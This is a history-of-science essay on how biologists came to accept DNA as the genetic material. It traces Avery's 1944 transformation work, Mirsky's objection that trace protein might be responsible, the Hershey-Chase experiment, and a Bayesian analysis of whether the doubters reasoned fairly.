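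Geneticists could map genes on chromosomes without knowing what genes were. In his 1933 Nobel lecture, Thomas Hunt Morgan said that geneticists did not agree whether genes were "real or purely fictitious", according to Works in Progress' *How we learned what genes are made of*. Most of those who thought genes were real assumed they were proteins. Chromosomes contain both protein and DNA, but proteins were already known to vary enormously and to account for the specific action of enzymes and antibodies.

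DNA looked far too simple to carry genetic information. Phoebus Levene, a chemist at the Rockefeller Institute, had proposed the tetranucleotide hypothesis, which held that DNA's four building blocks occur in equal amounts in a regular, repeating structure. That seemed to rule DNA out because such a structure allows so little variety. A protein chain of 100 amino acids, drawn from 20 kinds, can have about 10¹³⁰ different sequences, and a chain of 100 DNA units in any order could have about 10⁶⁰. But if the DNA chain only repeats one block of four different units, there are just 24 ways to arrange the block, however long the chain. The biophysicist Max Delbrück remembered DNA as a "stupid substance" that could do nothing specific.

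The hypothesis was wrong. In *The Transforming Principle*, his memoir of the discovery, McCarty calls the evidence for it neither rigorous nor convincing, but adds that no recent chemical work had seriously challenged it.

Biologists also doubted that they could learn anything about genes from bacteria. As late as 1942, Julian Huxley left bacteria out of his synthesis of genetics and natural selection because, he wrote, "they have no genes". Nobody had yet found DNA in pneumococci, although chemists had extracted the related nucleic acid RNA from them. Someone who held all these beliefs would have thought it very unlikely, before the experiment, that DNA carries a pneumococcus's heredity.

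### Purifying the transforming principle

Avery's group set out to transform a rough strain descended from type II. Rough bacteria sometimes regain their capsules unaided, but they always return to their original type, and this strain had never regained its capsule at all. If its descendants grew type III capsules, the information for making them must have come from the extract.

The extract came from type III pneumococci. *Studies on the Chemical Nature of the Substance Inducing Transformation of Pneumococcal Types* (Avery, MacLeod and McCarty, 1944) describes growing these bacteria in batches of up to 75 litres and heating them to 65°C, which killed them and disabled a bacterial enzyme that would have destroyed the transforming principle. The group washed the dead cells, extracted their contents with a bile salt, and shook the extract repeatedly with chloroform to remove protein. They digested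 the capsule sugar with an enzyme, then removed the enzyme with more chloroform. Then they added alcohol drop by drop until the active material separated out as fibres that wound around the stirring rod. A 75-litre batch yielded 10 to 25 milligrams of this material.

To measure the material's activity, they added some of it to broth containing the rough bacteria and a serum that made rough cells clump and sink. Transformed cells did not clump, so they clouded the liquid. The group then grew colonies from every tube to check the result.

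This system was unreliable. Batches of serum differed for reasons nobody understood, and only one of four rough variants from the same stock responded. Bearn quotes McCarty as saying that the laboratory notes from 1940 and 1941 were full of experiments that failed because "the system was off". Anyone who wanted to repeat the work would first have had to learn to handle these problems.

### What each test excluded

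The group next had to identify the fibres. They ran a series of tests, each of which gave evidence against an alternative to DNA.

| Test | Result | Counted against | Could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour tests for protein | Negative | A substance consisting mainly of protein | A few per cent of protein |
| Colour tests for nucleic acids | Strong for DNA; weak for RNA, as with pure animal DNA | RNA as the main component | A little RNA |
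| Ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus | 1.58 to 1.75, against 1.69 in theory for DNA | Large amounts of protein | A few per cent of protein |
| Two protein-digesting enzymes, trypsin and chymotrypsin | No loss of activity | Any protein that they digest | A resistant or shielded protein |
| An RNA-digesting enzyme | No loss of activity | RNA | Very little |
| Antiserum to type III | Faint traces of a reaction | Capsule sugar and, less strictly, protein | A small amount of protein |
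| Ultraviolet absorption | Strongest near 260 nanometres, as in nucleic acids | Protein or sugar as the main component | RNA, or a little protein |
| Ultracentrifuge and electric field | Activity moved with the DNA | A separate contaminant of different size or charge | A protein attached to the DNA |

The tests excluded some substances more convincingly than others. The evidence against the capsule sugar was excellent. The antiserum could detect the sugar at one part in five million, and as the group removed sugar from the extract, the reaction faded but the transforming activity did not. The evidence against RNA was also strong, because the enzyme that digests it was available in crystalline form. The group ran no specific test for fats, but these were less of a worry because washing crude material with alcohol and ether had not reduced its activity. Protein was harder to exclude. The group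 wanted to try pepsin, another protein-digesting enzyme, but it works only in acid, which destroys the transforming principle.

They also looked for enzymes that did destroy the transforming activity. Nobody at the Institute had a pure enzyme that digests DNA, so they tried crude preparations from dog intestine, rabbit bone, pig kidney, blood serum and pneumococci, and tested each on DNA from fish sperm and animal tissue. Only the preparations that broke down this DNA destroyed the transforming principle. Dog serum lost its ability to do either when heated to 60°C, while rabbit serum could still do both at 60°C but neither at 65°C. A different enzyme found in both sera survived heating better in dog serum, so dog serum was not simply more sensitive to heat overall. Fluoride also inhibited both effects. McCarty later described such results as "only correlations".

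As little as 0.003 micrograms of the best preparation transformed the bacteria in two of four tubes. Avery's group put this concentration at one part in 600 million.

### What the paper claimed and what Avery wrote to his brother

In a single cautious sentence at the end of the paper, Avery and colleagues concluded that the evidence "supports the belief" that a nucleic acid of the DNA kind is "the fundamental unit" of the transforming principle. They also acknowledged the main objection to their paper, that the activity might come from minute amounts of another substance, bound so closely to the DNA that their tests had missed it.

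They were just as careful about genes. Their findings very strongly suggested a gene: the new capsule was predictable, the bacteria passed it on through innumerable cultures, and the transformed cells yielded far more of the active substance than anyone had put in. They mentioned that Griffith had thought the substance was a kind of food and that others had likened it to a gene, a virus or an agent that causes tumours in chickens, but they did not choose among these ideas or offer their own. They did write that if others confirmed the result, nucleic acids must have "biological specificity" with an unknown chemical basis, which contradicted the usual view of DNA.

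According to Olby, the paper had no referees. Avery gave the manuscript to his friend Peyton Rous, who edited the Institute's journal, and asked him to treat it like a stranger's. Rous pencilled in many corrections and objected to a quotation from the physiologist J. B. Leathes, who had speculated that nucleic acids might one day prove more important than proteins. Avery and his co-authors removed the quotation, though it might have made the paper a little bolder.

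In private Avery went further. In May 1943 he wrote to his brother Roy, a bacteriologist at Vanderbilt University, that if the group was right, a known chemical could produce predictable, hereditary changes in cells, something geneticists had long dreamed of. The substance, he wrote, "sounds like a virus" and "may be a gene". He put that question aside because the group first had to identify the substance, and someone else could work out the rest. He also told Roy not to shout about it yet, since it would be embarrassing to have to retract. He understood how much the result could matter, but the letter doesn't show that he was sure of it. McCarty recalls that Avery still had "nagging doubts" in 1945, after the paper had appeared.

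### Mirsky's objection

Alfred Mirsky, the paper's most persistent critic, worked in the same institute and had supplied the animal DNA for the enzyme tests. He studied the combination of DNA and protein in cell nuclei and knew from experience how hard it is to separate the two. In a 1946 paper, he and Arthur Pollister argued that even the best "pure, protein-free" nucleic acid might contain 1 or 2 per cent protein. They said nobody had shown whether the transforming material contained that much, or whether the protein was essential to its activity. The active agent might therefore be DNA alone or DNA combined with a protein, and they thought claiming more would go beyond the evidence.

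Mirsky's figures for what the tests could detect were reasonable. In his experience, the Millon test, one of the two colour tests for protein that Avery's group used, could miss as much as 5 per cent protein. The ratio of nitrogen to phosphorus was not much more sensitive. Protein contains about 16 per cent nitrogen and almost no phosphorus, so it raises the ratio, but only slightly, because DNA itself contains about 15 per cent nitrogen. Adding 2 per cent protein to pure DNA would raise the ratio from 1.69 to about 1.73, a change too small to notice when the four preparations in the 1944 paper ranged from 1.58 to 1.75.

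Olby points out that Mirsky did not discuss the antiserum test, but it would have been only about as sensitive as his objection required. The test could detect pneumococcal protein at one part in 50,000, or 20 micrograms per cubic centimetre. The purified material was already very viscous at one milligram per cubic centimetre, and in a solution of that strength, 20 micrograms would be 2 per cent of the material.

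The potency of the material also does little to rule out a trace impurity, though Bearn counts it among the reasons for thinking that one was not responsible. McCarty did the calculation soon after the paper came out. If a DNA molecule weighs a million times as much as a hydrogen atom, the smallest active dose contained more than a billion DNA molecules. If only a thousandth of the material was protein, the dose also contained millions of protein molecules. At Mirsky's 2 per cent, there would have been hundreds of millions, in a tube that had started with a few thousand bacteria. McCarty was discouraged because he saw no prospect of purifying the DNA far enough to remove them all.

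The defenders' better argument came from the purification. The crude extract contained a great deal of protein. As the group removed it, they lost no transforming activity, and the activity per unit of weight rose. If a protein were responsible, it would have had to survive repeated shaking with chloroform, resist two digestive enzymes, and travel with the DNA in the centrifuge and the electric field. McCarty thought this was unlikely. But these requirements are not independent, so they are weaker evidence against a protein than they seem. A protein bound tightly to DNA and shielded by it would meet them all, and Mirsky had that sort of protein in mind.

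Olby finds Mirsky inconsistent. In 1946 Mirsky complained that the bile salt used in the extraction was likely to denature proteins (spoil their natural shape). In 1947 he dismissed the tests with trypsin and chymotrypsin, arguing that these enzymes attack only denatured proteins. But if the bile salt had denatured the proteins, the enzymes should have been able to attack them.

### The purified enzyme

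McCarty decided that a pure enzyme for digesting DNA would be more convincing than purer DNA. He struggled to make one until the summer of 1944, when he visited Moses Kunitz at the Institute's laboratories in Princeton. Kunitz was crystallising other enzymes from beef pancreas, and McCarty found the enzyme he wanted in a precipitate that Kunitz had been throwing away. He later discovered that German chemists had published a similar purification in 1941, in a journal that the war had kept out of New York's libraries.

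McCarty and Avery published the results in 1946. Less than 0.01 micrograms of the enzyme per cubic centimetre destroyed all transforming activity within half an hour. The enzyme was not perfectly pure and could digest a little protein, but McCarty needed 100,000 times as much of it to detect this. The enzyme also needs either magnesium or manganese to work, and citrate stops it from digesting DNA when the metal is magnesium but not when it is manganese. McCarty found that citrate protected the transforming principle in the same way, with magnesium but not with manganese. It would be odd for an unknown protein-digesting impurity to follow the same pattern.

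How much this result proved depends on the rival explanation. If a stray protein had been the active agent on its own, the result would have been very improbable, so the likelihood ratio in favour of DNA was enormous and that explanation could be ruled out. But if the agent was a protein that works only while attached to intact DNA, destroying the DNA would also have stopped it, so the likelihood ratio was close to one. Mirsky accepted the first conclusion. He wrote in 1946 that Avery's group had shown "decisively" that DNA was an essential part of the agent, but he still questioned whether it was the only part.

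McCarty and Avery anticipated the objection that DNA merely carries an active protein. They replied that its main support was the traditional view that nucleic acids have no specificity. They also pointed out that a very slight breakdown of the DNA, barely enough to make the solution less viscous, caused a marked loss of activity, as one would expect if the message were in the DNA chain. This is only modest evidence against the objection, since nobody knew how much damage DNA could take and still act as a carrier.

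The French microbiologist André Boivin told Mirsky in 1947 that the burden of proof now lay on anyone who believed in an active protein in an inactive nucleic acid. Rollin Hotchkiss, who took McCarty's place in the laboratory in 1946, purified the transforming DNA further and analysed it for protein, lowering the limit on how much could remain. McCarty credits him with soon persuading most biochemists that the contaminating protein was a myth. Kunitz crystallised the DNA-digesting enzyme in 1948, and Hotchkiss found that the crystallised enzyme destroyed the transforming activity even more effectively than McCarty's preparation.

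Mirsky was not persuaded. In 1950 he wrote that protein might still be necessary, in quantities too small for the tests to detect. His 1946 objection had specified an amount of protein and explained why each test could have missed it, so others could check for it. The 1950 version was much harder to answer, because no analysis can prove that the amount of protein is exactly zero.

### Gene, mutagen or virus?

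Among people who accepted that the substance was DNA, one popular view was that it was a mutagen, something that alters a cell's genes without being a gene itself. In 1941, before anyone knew what the substance was, the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky had described transformation as a specific mutation produced by a specific treatment, and George Beadle took a similar view in 1948. Dobzhansky was excited that somebody had at last produced a chosen mutation, and much less interested in what had produced it.

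On this reading, the experiment identified a chemical that acts on genes and left open what genes are made of. But transformed bacteria produced much more of the transforming substance than they had received, and there was no obvious reason why a mutagen would multiply. Bearn points to another finding from 1946: rough bacteria, which cannot make a capsule, contain DNA that looked chemically the same as the active kind yet did not transform anything. McCarty and Avery suggested that a bacterium's DNA includes many different molecules, each controlling a different function, and that the rough cells lacked the one for the capsule. Bearn calls this a full genetic interpretation "which refuses to use the word". Skeptics could still doubt it while the capsule was the only trait anyone had transferred.

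Wendell Stanley, who had crystallised a plant virus in the 1930s, compared the transforming principle to a virus. Viruses also multiply and change the cells they enter. At a meeting Stanley organised in April 1946, McCarty argued against the comparison, pointing out that enzymes that digest nucleic acids easily destroyed the transforming principle but left viruses unharmed. He added that the nucleic acid in a virus might carry some of the virus's specificity. Stanley paid no attention. He admitted in 1970 that if he had taken the 1944 paper seriously, he would have tested whether the nucleic acid of his own virus was infectious. Someone else in his laboratory showed that it was, more than a decade after the paper appeared.

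Hermann Muller, who had discovered that X-rays cause mutations, thought the transforming substance was a gene partly because he doubted that it was pure DNA. In January 1946 he heard Mirsky argue that protein was still attached to the DNA, too tightly for ordinary methods to detect. Muller concluded that Avery had extracted free chromosomes or pieces of them, which entered the rough bacteria and exchanged parts with the chromosomes already there. This was close to how transformation works, although he reasoned partly from a mistaken belief about what the substance contained. In a lecture published in 1947, he said it was still an open question whether the specificity lay in the nucleic acid or in the protein.

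Sewall Wright, another leading geneticist, did not include protein in his explanation. He wrote in 1945 that the results suggested the "isolation and transfer of a gene" rather than the production of a mutation. Within three years of the paper, leading geneticists had variously called the transforming principle a gene, a gene with its protein, and a mutagen.

At a symposium in 1947, Boivin reported that he had transformed colon bacilli with DNA, and he made the boldest claim, that every gene, probably in higher organisms too, is a particular DNA molecule. McCarty calls this a fine statement of what his own group believed but had been too reticent to say. Boivin was right about genes, but other laboratories could not reproduce his transformation, and his evidence lost credibility. Biologists would have been right to reject the experiment, even though anyone it convinced would have ended up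 with a true belief about genes.

### A well-known paper

Some influential scientists knew about the work before it was published. Delbrück was at Vanderbilt with Roy Avery, and remembered reading Oswald Avery's letter to Roy about it on the day it came. Salvador Luria, who worked with Delbrück on viruses that infect bacteria, visited Oswald Avery in New York by the spring of 1943 and heard a full account. Neither changed his research. Delbrück said later that even if genes were DNA, this only meant that "some goddamn other macromolecule" carried the specificity. He wanted to know how genes reproduce, and did not expect their chemistry to explain it.

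Others changed course at once. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff read the paper and switched his laboratory from fat-carrying proteins to nucleic acids, according to the National Library of Medicine's *After the Discovery*. He reasoned that if DNA carries specificity, DNA from different species must differ chemically, and by 1950 he had shown that it does. Joshua Lederberg, then a student, wrote in his diary of the "excruciating pleasure" of reading Avery and called the work "unlimited in its implications" (reprinted in The Scientist's *'Unlimited in its Implications...'*). He and Francis Ryan tried to transform a bread mould with DNA, and when that failed, Lederberg began looking for genes in bacteria by other means.

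Some scientists also ignored the paper. A year after it appeared, none of the speakers at a conference on gene action in microorganisms mentioned transformation. But transformation was a prominent topic at the Cold Spring Harbor symposium on heredity in microorganisms in the summer of 1946. *The Chemical Characterization of the Gene* (Stegenga, 2011) examines what the participants wrote. One found the transforming principle hard to distinguish from a virus. Alfred Hershey called transformation a transmission of genetic material, but did not say what the material was. Another speaker praised Avery and McCarty's "classical investigations" but described their substance as a nucleoprotein, a compound of nucleic acid and protein, although they had denied that it was one.

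McCarty spoke there, mainly about the serum and other conditions that transformation requires. He later thought he should have presented the evidence for DNA instead, since many of the geneticists had probably never heard it. After the talk, one of them told him that since his group had shown that nucleic acid was not responsible, they should now find out what was. Bentley Glass, who also attended, recalled a more ordinary doubt, that the purification was not complete enough for everyone to be sure the protein was gone.

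Other papers cited the 1944 paper more than 300 times between 1945 and 1954. Stegenga observes that many of these citations came from a handful of people, most of whom had worked on transformation, and that other citations were vague about what the work had established. Bearn adds that geneticists who studied microbes did not cite it often. Citations can show that people knew about a paper, but not that they believed it. Lederberg thought the count was too low, because the work was so familiar that people referred to it without citing it.

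The prizes are more informative, because the committees had to give reasons. The New York Academy of Medicine gave Avery its gold medal in October 1944 for identifying the transforming principle as DNA, and predicted far-reaching consequences for biology. The Royal Society of London gave him the Copley Medal in 1945 for bringing chemical methods into the study of immunity, and its official reasons didn't mention DNA. But its president, Sir Henry Dale, praised the new work in his public address and said one was tempted to call the substance "the gene in solution". Avery's 1947 Lasker Award was also for his research on immunity and disease. Stegenga takes these reasons as a sign of a muted reception, and on the whole they are. But McCarty won the Eli Lilly Award, one of the few for young bacteriologists, in 1946 for the enzyme work, so bacteriologists at least thought well of it.

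Avery never won the Nobel Prize, though he received 38 nominations, some for his earlier work on immunity. According to the Nobel Foundation's own history, which McCarty quotes, the discovery "aroused much interest", but some people expressed doubts and the committee found it desirable to postpone an award. By the same account, not everyone accepted the finding until Hershey and Martha Chase published their experiment on a bacterial virus in 1952, three years before Avery died.

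## Why was DNA accepted by the early 1950s, and had the doubters been reasonable?

Many textbooks and the Nobel Foundation credit a single 1952 experiment on a bacterial virus with convincing biologists. That experiment is easier to picture than Avery's work, but it did no more to answer Mirsky's objection that a trace of protein might be responsible. Biologists believed it more readily, largely because they had learned a lot about bacteria and DNA since 1944.

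### The blender experiment

The experiment used phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and consist of little more than DNA and protein. A phage attaches to a bacterium, and within about half an hour the bacterium bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. Something from the original phage must direct their production. Protein contains sulphur, which DNA lacks, and DNA contains phosphorus, of which phage protein has hardly any. Hershey and Chase therefore labelled phages with radioactive sulphur or radioactive phosphorus and measured where each label went (*Independent Functions of Viral Protein and Nucleic Acid in Growth of Bacteriophage*, 1952).

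Hershey and Chase let phages attach to bacteria and then churned the mixture in a kitchen blender, which tore phage material off the outside of the cells.

| | Sulphur (protein) | Phosphorus (DNA) |
|---|---|---|
| Came off the bacteria in the blender | 75 per cent | 15 per cent |
| Reached the next generation of phages | Less than 1 per cent | 30 per cent or more |

The churned bacteria could still produce new phages, so they no longer needed whatever the blender had removed.

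Other tests were consistent with this. A sudden change in salt concentration burst the phages, leaving protein shells that still stuck to bacteria and loose DNA that did not. Formaldehyde-treated phages attached to bacteria but kept their DNA. Hershey and Chase concluded that the protein is a coat that protects the DNA and helps inject it into the cell.

Hershey and Chase claimed even less than Avery's group had. They wrote that the sulphur-containing protein probably has no function in the growth of phages inside the cell, and that "the DNA has some function." They warned that "further chemical inferences should not be drawn from the experiments presented."

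### The same gap in the evidence

The warning was justified, because a quarter of the sulphur had stayed with the bacteria. A phage is roughly half protein and half DNA by weight, so more than a fifth of the phage material left on or in the cells was protein, far more than the 1 or 2 per cent that had worried Mirsky. Most of this protein probably belonged to shells that the blender had failed to dislodge, but the blender figures alone can't show that.

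The figures for the next generation are better evidence, since hardly any sulphur reached the new phages. But Wyatt (1972), in *When does Information become Knowledge?*, points out that genetic material need not pass on its own atoms. If a cell made entirely new copies of it, none of the label would appear in the offspring. The sulphur label also could not detect a protein without sulphur, such as those that bind to DNA in the sperm of some fish, and Hershey and Chase said they had not determined whether any sulphur-free material other than DNA entered the cell. Wyatt adds that phages inject some essential proteins along with their DNA.

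Stegenga thinks that contamination was as great a danger here as in Avery's work, and Bearn thinks the phage data did much less to rule it out than Avery's did. Cobb (2016), in *A Speculative History of DNA*, goes furthest, arguing that contamination was so great that the experiment did not show DNA to be the genetic material even of viruses. Hershey himself told a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor in 1953 that DNA was probably not the only thing that determined heredity. On its own, the experiment was weaker evidence than Avery and McCarty had by 1946, when they had the purified enzyme. Yet Wyatt was surprised that critics who had so often cited contamination against Avery did not raise it here.

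Accounts of the initial response differ. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had joined Max Delbrück's phage group in 1948, remembered the experiment's effect as "immediate and dramatic". James Watson recalled that when he read out a long letter from Hershey about the experiment to more than 400 microbiologists in Oxford in the spring of 1952, almost none of them seemed interested. Both memories may be accurate, since Stent knew the phage workers best and they were the most likely to care about a phage experiment.

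### What biologists had learned since 1944

In 1946 Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum showed that bacteria have genes. They mixed two strains of colon bacteria, each of which had lost the ability to make different nutrients, and found a few descendants that could make all of them because they had combined working genes from both strains. Bearn quotes Lederberg as saying a year later that he could find no appreciable difference between gene exchange in these bacteria and in the organisms geneticists usually studied. After that, it was much harder to dismiss transformation as an oddity of organisms without genes.

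Erwin Chargaff removed the main reason for thinking DNA too simple. Under the tetranucleotide hypothesis, the four bases that distinguish DNA's building blocks, adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) and cytosine (C), should each make up a quarter of the total. Chargaff found that the proportions differ between species. For example, adenine makes up about 30 per cent of the bases in human DNA but only about 17 per cent in the tuberculosis bacterium. He also noticed that in every species, to within the accuracy of his measurements,

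A = T and G = C, so that A + G = T + C.

By 1950 Chargaff was writing that his results disproved the tetranucleotide hypothesis. The results did not show that DNA carries information, or even that its sequence is irregular, since a longer repeating block could also give unequal proportions. But there was no longer a good chemical reason to think that DNA could not carry information.

Transformation also worked for traits other than the capsule. Rollin Hotchkiss reported in 1951 that DNA from penicillin-resistant pneumococci could make other pneumococci resistant, and in 1953 Hattie Alexander and Grace Leidy transferred streptomycin resistance in a different bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae*. Some biologists had thought the transforming principle was a chemical that happened to trigger one particular change. That became less plausible with each new trait, because each would have needed its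 own trigger, and every trigger would have had to be in the DNA.

A different kind of evidence came from measuring the contents of cells. Cobb describes how the cell biologist Daniel Mazia proposed in 1950 that any genetic material must meet two conditions. Every cell with a full double set of chromosomes should contain the same amount of it, and that amount should double for ordinary cell division and halve when eggs and sperm form. Even with the crude methods of the time, biologists could see that no protein or group of proteins met these conditions. This helped persuade Mazia, rather reluctantly, to accept DNA. His argument did not depend on purifying anything, so a trace of protein in a sample could not have misled him.

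Some influential biologists had therefore accepted the case for DNA before the blender experiment. Wyatt found that Bentley Glass, summing up a 1951 symposium, called the transforming agent "akin to if not identical with the genetic units" and thought it was in all likelihood DNA. Others still hesitated. At Cold Spring Harbor that year, one participant asked whether a virus might be contaminating the DNA.

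### How independent was the second method?

Robustness is agreement between results from methods that would fail for different reasons. Stegenga thinks the phage experiment mattered mainly because it gave biologists an argument from robustness. Avery's group had purified a substance and added it to bacteria, while Hershey and Chase had followed labels in a virus without purifying anything. For example, neither Avery's unreliable serum system nor poor stripping in Hershey and Chase's blender could have affected both experiments.

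But a sulphur-free protein bound tightly to DNA could have misled both groups, so the two methods were less independent than they look on the point in dispute. Mazia's measurements did not have this weakness, and they probably deserve some of the credit that textbooks give to the blender experiment.

The two experiments also shared a history. Cobb reports that Hershey had followed the work of Avery's laboratory closely, and that in 1950 and 1951 several of Hershey's colleagues wondered whether a phage might act like a hypodermic syringe full of transforming principle. Cobb argues that without Avery's work, nobody would have found data of this quality convincing. McCarty thought that the phage workers would never have turned to DNA without the pneumococcal evidence. Biologists in 1952 were therefore not judging the phage experiment on its merits alone, though this does not make its data any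 less independent.

### The double helix and the remaining doubters

In 1953, Watson and Crick proposed that DNA is a double helix in which adenine on one strand always pairs with thymine on the other, and guanine with cytosine. This pairing explained Chargaff's ratios. The bases along a strand can come in any order, and Watson and Crick proposed that this order is the code that carries genetic information. Salvador Luria admitted that the phage group had not thought it very important whether genes were protein or nucleic acid, but he later said that in the double helix "one saw immediately" the properties of the gene.

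But Luria already had reasons to connect genes with DNA. Cobb suggests that if biologists had still been sure that genes were proteins, they might have taken the double helix for a kind of scaffolding inside chromosomes and assumed that its sequence was repetitive. The structure showed how genes could be made of DNA, as the earlier experiments had suggested, but it was not by itself evidence that they were.

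It did not convince everyone, either. In Cobb's view, there was no single moment when scientists realised that genes are made of DNA, and through the 1950s they treated the idea that this was true of all organisms as a "working hypothesis". A good general textbook of 1952 spent less than a page on transformation and did not mention Avery. *Advances in Genetics*, an annual volume of reviews, did not refer to his work until 1955. Stegenga cites Gaster's study of textbooks, which found that leading ones still described genes as proteins or nucleoproteins in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1961, three years after Meselson and Stahl published their experiment on how cells copy DNA, R. V. Eck still allowed in *Nature* that genes might be proteins.

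### Did people miss the paper?

Geneticists may not have come across Avery's paper, which appeared in a medical journal. Wyatt counted 36 copies of that journal in British libraries in 1944, at least 20 of them in medical or veterinary libraries. The paper's title and summary did not mention genes or mutations. McCarty wrote the abstract for *Biological Abstracts*, which filed it under immunology, so a geneticist looking under "gene", "heredity" or "mutation" would not have found it.

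But news of the work also travelled in other ways. Macfarlane Burnet, an Australian virologist, visited Avery shortly before publication and wrote to his wife that Avery had achieved "nothing less than the isolation of a pure gene". He then went to Cold Spring Harbor and California, where he saw the geneticists George Beadle and Edward Tatum. Wyatt does not think poor indexing was the whole explanation either. He concludes that new information becomes knowledge only when people can fit it into accepted ideas without too much difficulty. Classical geneticists could not use transformation in their own experiments, and the evidence covered only one trait in one bacterium.

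Some people have blamed the war for the delay. The biochemist N. W. Pirie argued that scientific communication did not properly restart until 1947, so biologists took up Avery's explanation about as quickly as anyone could have expected. Stegenga replies that the war should then have muted criticism as much as praise, and that critics evidently had no trouble being heard. Mirsky is a poor test of this, since he worked in the same institute as Avery and did not depend on wartime communication to learn of his work. A better argument against Pirie is that American geneticists were still doubtful in 1950, whereas the war may account for two or three years of delay, mainly in Europe.

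Wendell Stanley thought that Avery's group had been too timid and should have promoted their conclusions vigorously. René Dubos, who worked with Avery, traced this caution to speculations Avery published in 1916 and 1917, which others soon refuted. Bearn doubts that the caution explains the delay in accepting DNA. McCarty and Avery wrote much more firmly in 1946, with no more effect, and Sewall Wright, a leading geneticist, had been even bolder in 1945.

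The historian Ute Deichmann doubts that Avery's paper had a poor reception. In a 2004 study quoted by Stegenga, she took the paper's many citations in different fields as evidence of "immediate appreciation", including the recognition that Avery might have isolated a gene. She is right that biologists did not neglect the paper, but they disagreed widely about what it showed.

### Was the discovery premature?

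The best-known explanation is that the discovery came too early. Stent, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), calls a discovery premature if a series of simple logical steps cannot connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge. He meant that geneticists could not do much with Avery's result, not that they had overlooked it or thought it unimportant.

Stent's evidence was a 1950 symposium marking fifty years of genetics. Only one of the 20 essayists made more than a passing reference to Avery's discovery, and he, a colleague of Avery's, doubted that the transforming principle was pure DNA. Hermann Muller wrote about the nature of the gene without mentioning Avery or DNA. According to Stent, the tetranucleotide hypothesis had kept people from connecting Avery's result with what they already knew. Once Chargaff had disproved it, they could make that connection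 for the 1952 phage result, which had the effect that Avery's had not.

Bearn objects that nearly every surprising result would count as premature by this definition, and that some geneticists, including Wright and Muller, did make the connection that Stent thought was missing.

Another difficulty is that prematurity may describe how people treat both true and false claims, but it does not help anyone tell them apart. One of Stent's own examples shows this. In the 1960s some psychologists reported that they could transfer the memory of a task by injecting tissue extract from a trained animal into an untrained one. Other laboratories had trouble repeating the experiments, and few brain scientists bothered to check them. Stent regarded the theory as premature "whether true or false". According to UC Press' *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, which introduces a later book on the subject,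 he thought it appropriate for scientists to ignore premature claims. Scientists who followed that advice would probably have been right to ignore memory transfer, but they would also have ignored Avery's work on DNA, which was a mistake.

The advice still has some merit. Stent quotes the chemist Michael Polanyi, whose correct theory of how gases stick to solids was generally rejected after 1914. Even so, Polanyi thought that a community of researchers needs a shared view of nature, and must usually set contrary evidence aside in the hope that it will prove false or irrelevant. Most such evidence probably does, but a community that never checked any of it would have no way of finding the exceptions.

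### Doubting and not knowing what to do next

Bearn thinks the difficulty was practical, because many scientists could believe that genes were DNA and still not know which experiment to do next. He borrows the historian Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, an achievement that gives a community problems and solutions to use as models. Avery had solved a puzzle that Fred Griffith set in 1928, but his paper did not show geneticists how to study heredity through chemistry.

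The people who responded to Avery's 1944 work on DNA went in different directions, and only Chargaff took up what now looks like the obvious question of how the chemistry of DNA differs between species. The double helix finally gave everyone something to work on. Delbrück called it "a marvelous fixed point from which to start" on how genes copy themselves and how cells read them.

This explains well why people who believed Avery did so little about it, but not why others disbelieved him. Mirsky, for example, doubted Avery but did not lack ideas for experiments. Stegenga explains the disbelief better. He argues that a community interprets a result in its evidential context, meaning the other findings and assumptions it holds at the time. To treat Avery's data as evidence about genes in general, a biologist had to assume that pneumococci have genes and that DNA can vary. Few biologists had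 good grounds for either assumption in 1944, but most had good grounds for both by 1951.

A change in the surrounding evidence also explains why biologists overlooked a weakness in the phage experiment after holding the same weakness against Avery. Bearn is tempted by a less flattering explanation, that members of the phage group were loyal to phages and let phage data convince them when better data from pneumococci had not. The two explanations are hard to separate because the phage data arrived after the surrounding evidence had changed. But loyalty doesn't explain why Glass, who didn't work on phages, had accepted DNA the year before.

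### The same evidence and different conclusions

Stegenga also cites a formal analysis by the philosopher Eleonora Cresto, who concludes that Avery's group and critics such as Mirsky could both have been rational even though they disagreed about the same evidence. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen.

Suppose that before the 1944 experiment everyone gives the claim that genes are DNA a probability of 0.1, and that the only alternative is protein. If DNA is the active agent, the experiment has a probability of 0.9 of turning out as it did. People disagree about the other case. Avery's group, who had spent years removing protein, think that if protein were the agent there would be only a 0.01 chance of getting these results. A sceptic, who knows how firmly protein clings to DNA and how much of it the tests can miss, puts that chance at 0.3. By Bayes' theorem,

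new probability = (prior × 0.9) / (prior × 0.9 + (1 − prior) × chance of the result if protein is the agent).

| | Prior for DNA | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avery's group, after one experiment | 0.1 | 90 | 0.91 |
| Sceptic, after one experiment | 0.1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Sceptic, after two independent experiments | 0.1 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Sceptic, after two experiments and a change of background | 0.5 | 9 | 0.9 |

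Avery's group and the sceptic start with the same opinion of DNA and see the same data. They differ only over how easily the tests could have missed a protein, yet Avery's group ends up nearly sure that the answer is DNA, while the sceptic still thinks protein is three times as likely as DNA.

A second experiment of equal strength raises the sceptic's probability to 0.5. Reaching 0.9 by experiments alone would take four in total, but if other discoveries raise the prior from 0.1 to 0.5, two are enough. Chargaff's base ratios and Lederberg and Tatum's work on bacteria may have raised the prior in this way. Both removed reasons for thinking it nearly impossible that genes are DNA, although neither tested whether they are.

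The second experiment has its full effect only if it is independent of the first. If one tightly bound protein could have misled both groups, a sceptic who suspects this learns little from the phage experiment, and their estimate stays close to 0.25.

The result also depends heavily on the invented figure of 0.3. If it were 0.1, the sceptic would reach 0.5 after the first experiment. Such a calculation shows only that someone with these opinions would be reasoning consistently, as Mayo objected when Dorling offered similar figures. Judging whether the doubters' opinions were fair requires looking at what they knew about the tests.

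### Had the doubters been reasonable?

The doubters had good grounds in 1944. The tests could miss a few per cent of protein, nobody had a pure enzyme that digests DNA, and the best chemistry of the day made DNA look incapable of carrying information.

The history of the tobacco mosaic virus also shows that Mirsky's concern was realistic. In the 1930s Stanley concluded that the active part of the virus was a protein, and Cobb notes that he won a Nobel Prize in 1946 for this mistaken claim. His purified crystals also contained about 6 per cent RNA, and in the 1950s researchers showed that this minor component was the infectious part. Stanley's answer had fitted what biologists expected of genes, and they might have avoided the error if they had questioned his protein claim as rigorously as Mirsky questioned Avery's claim about DNA.

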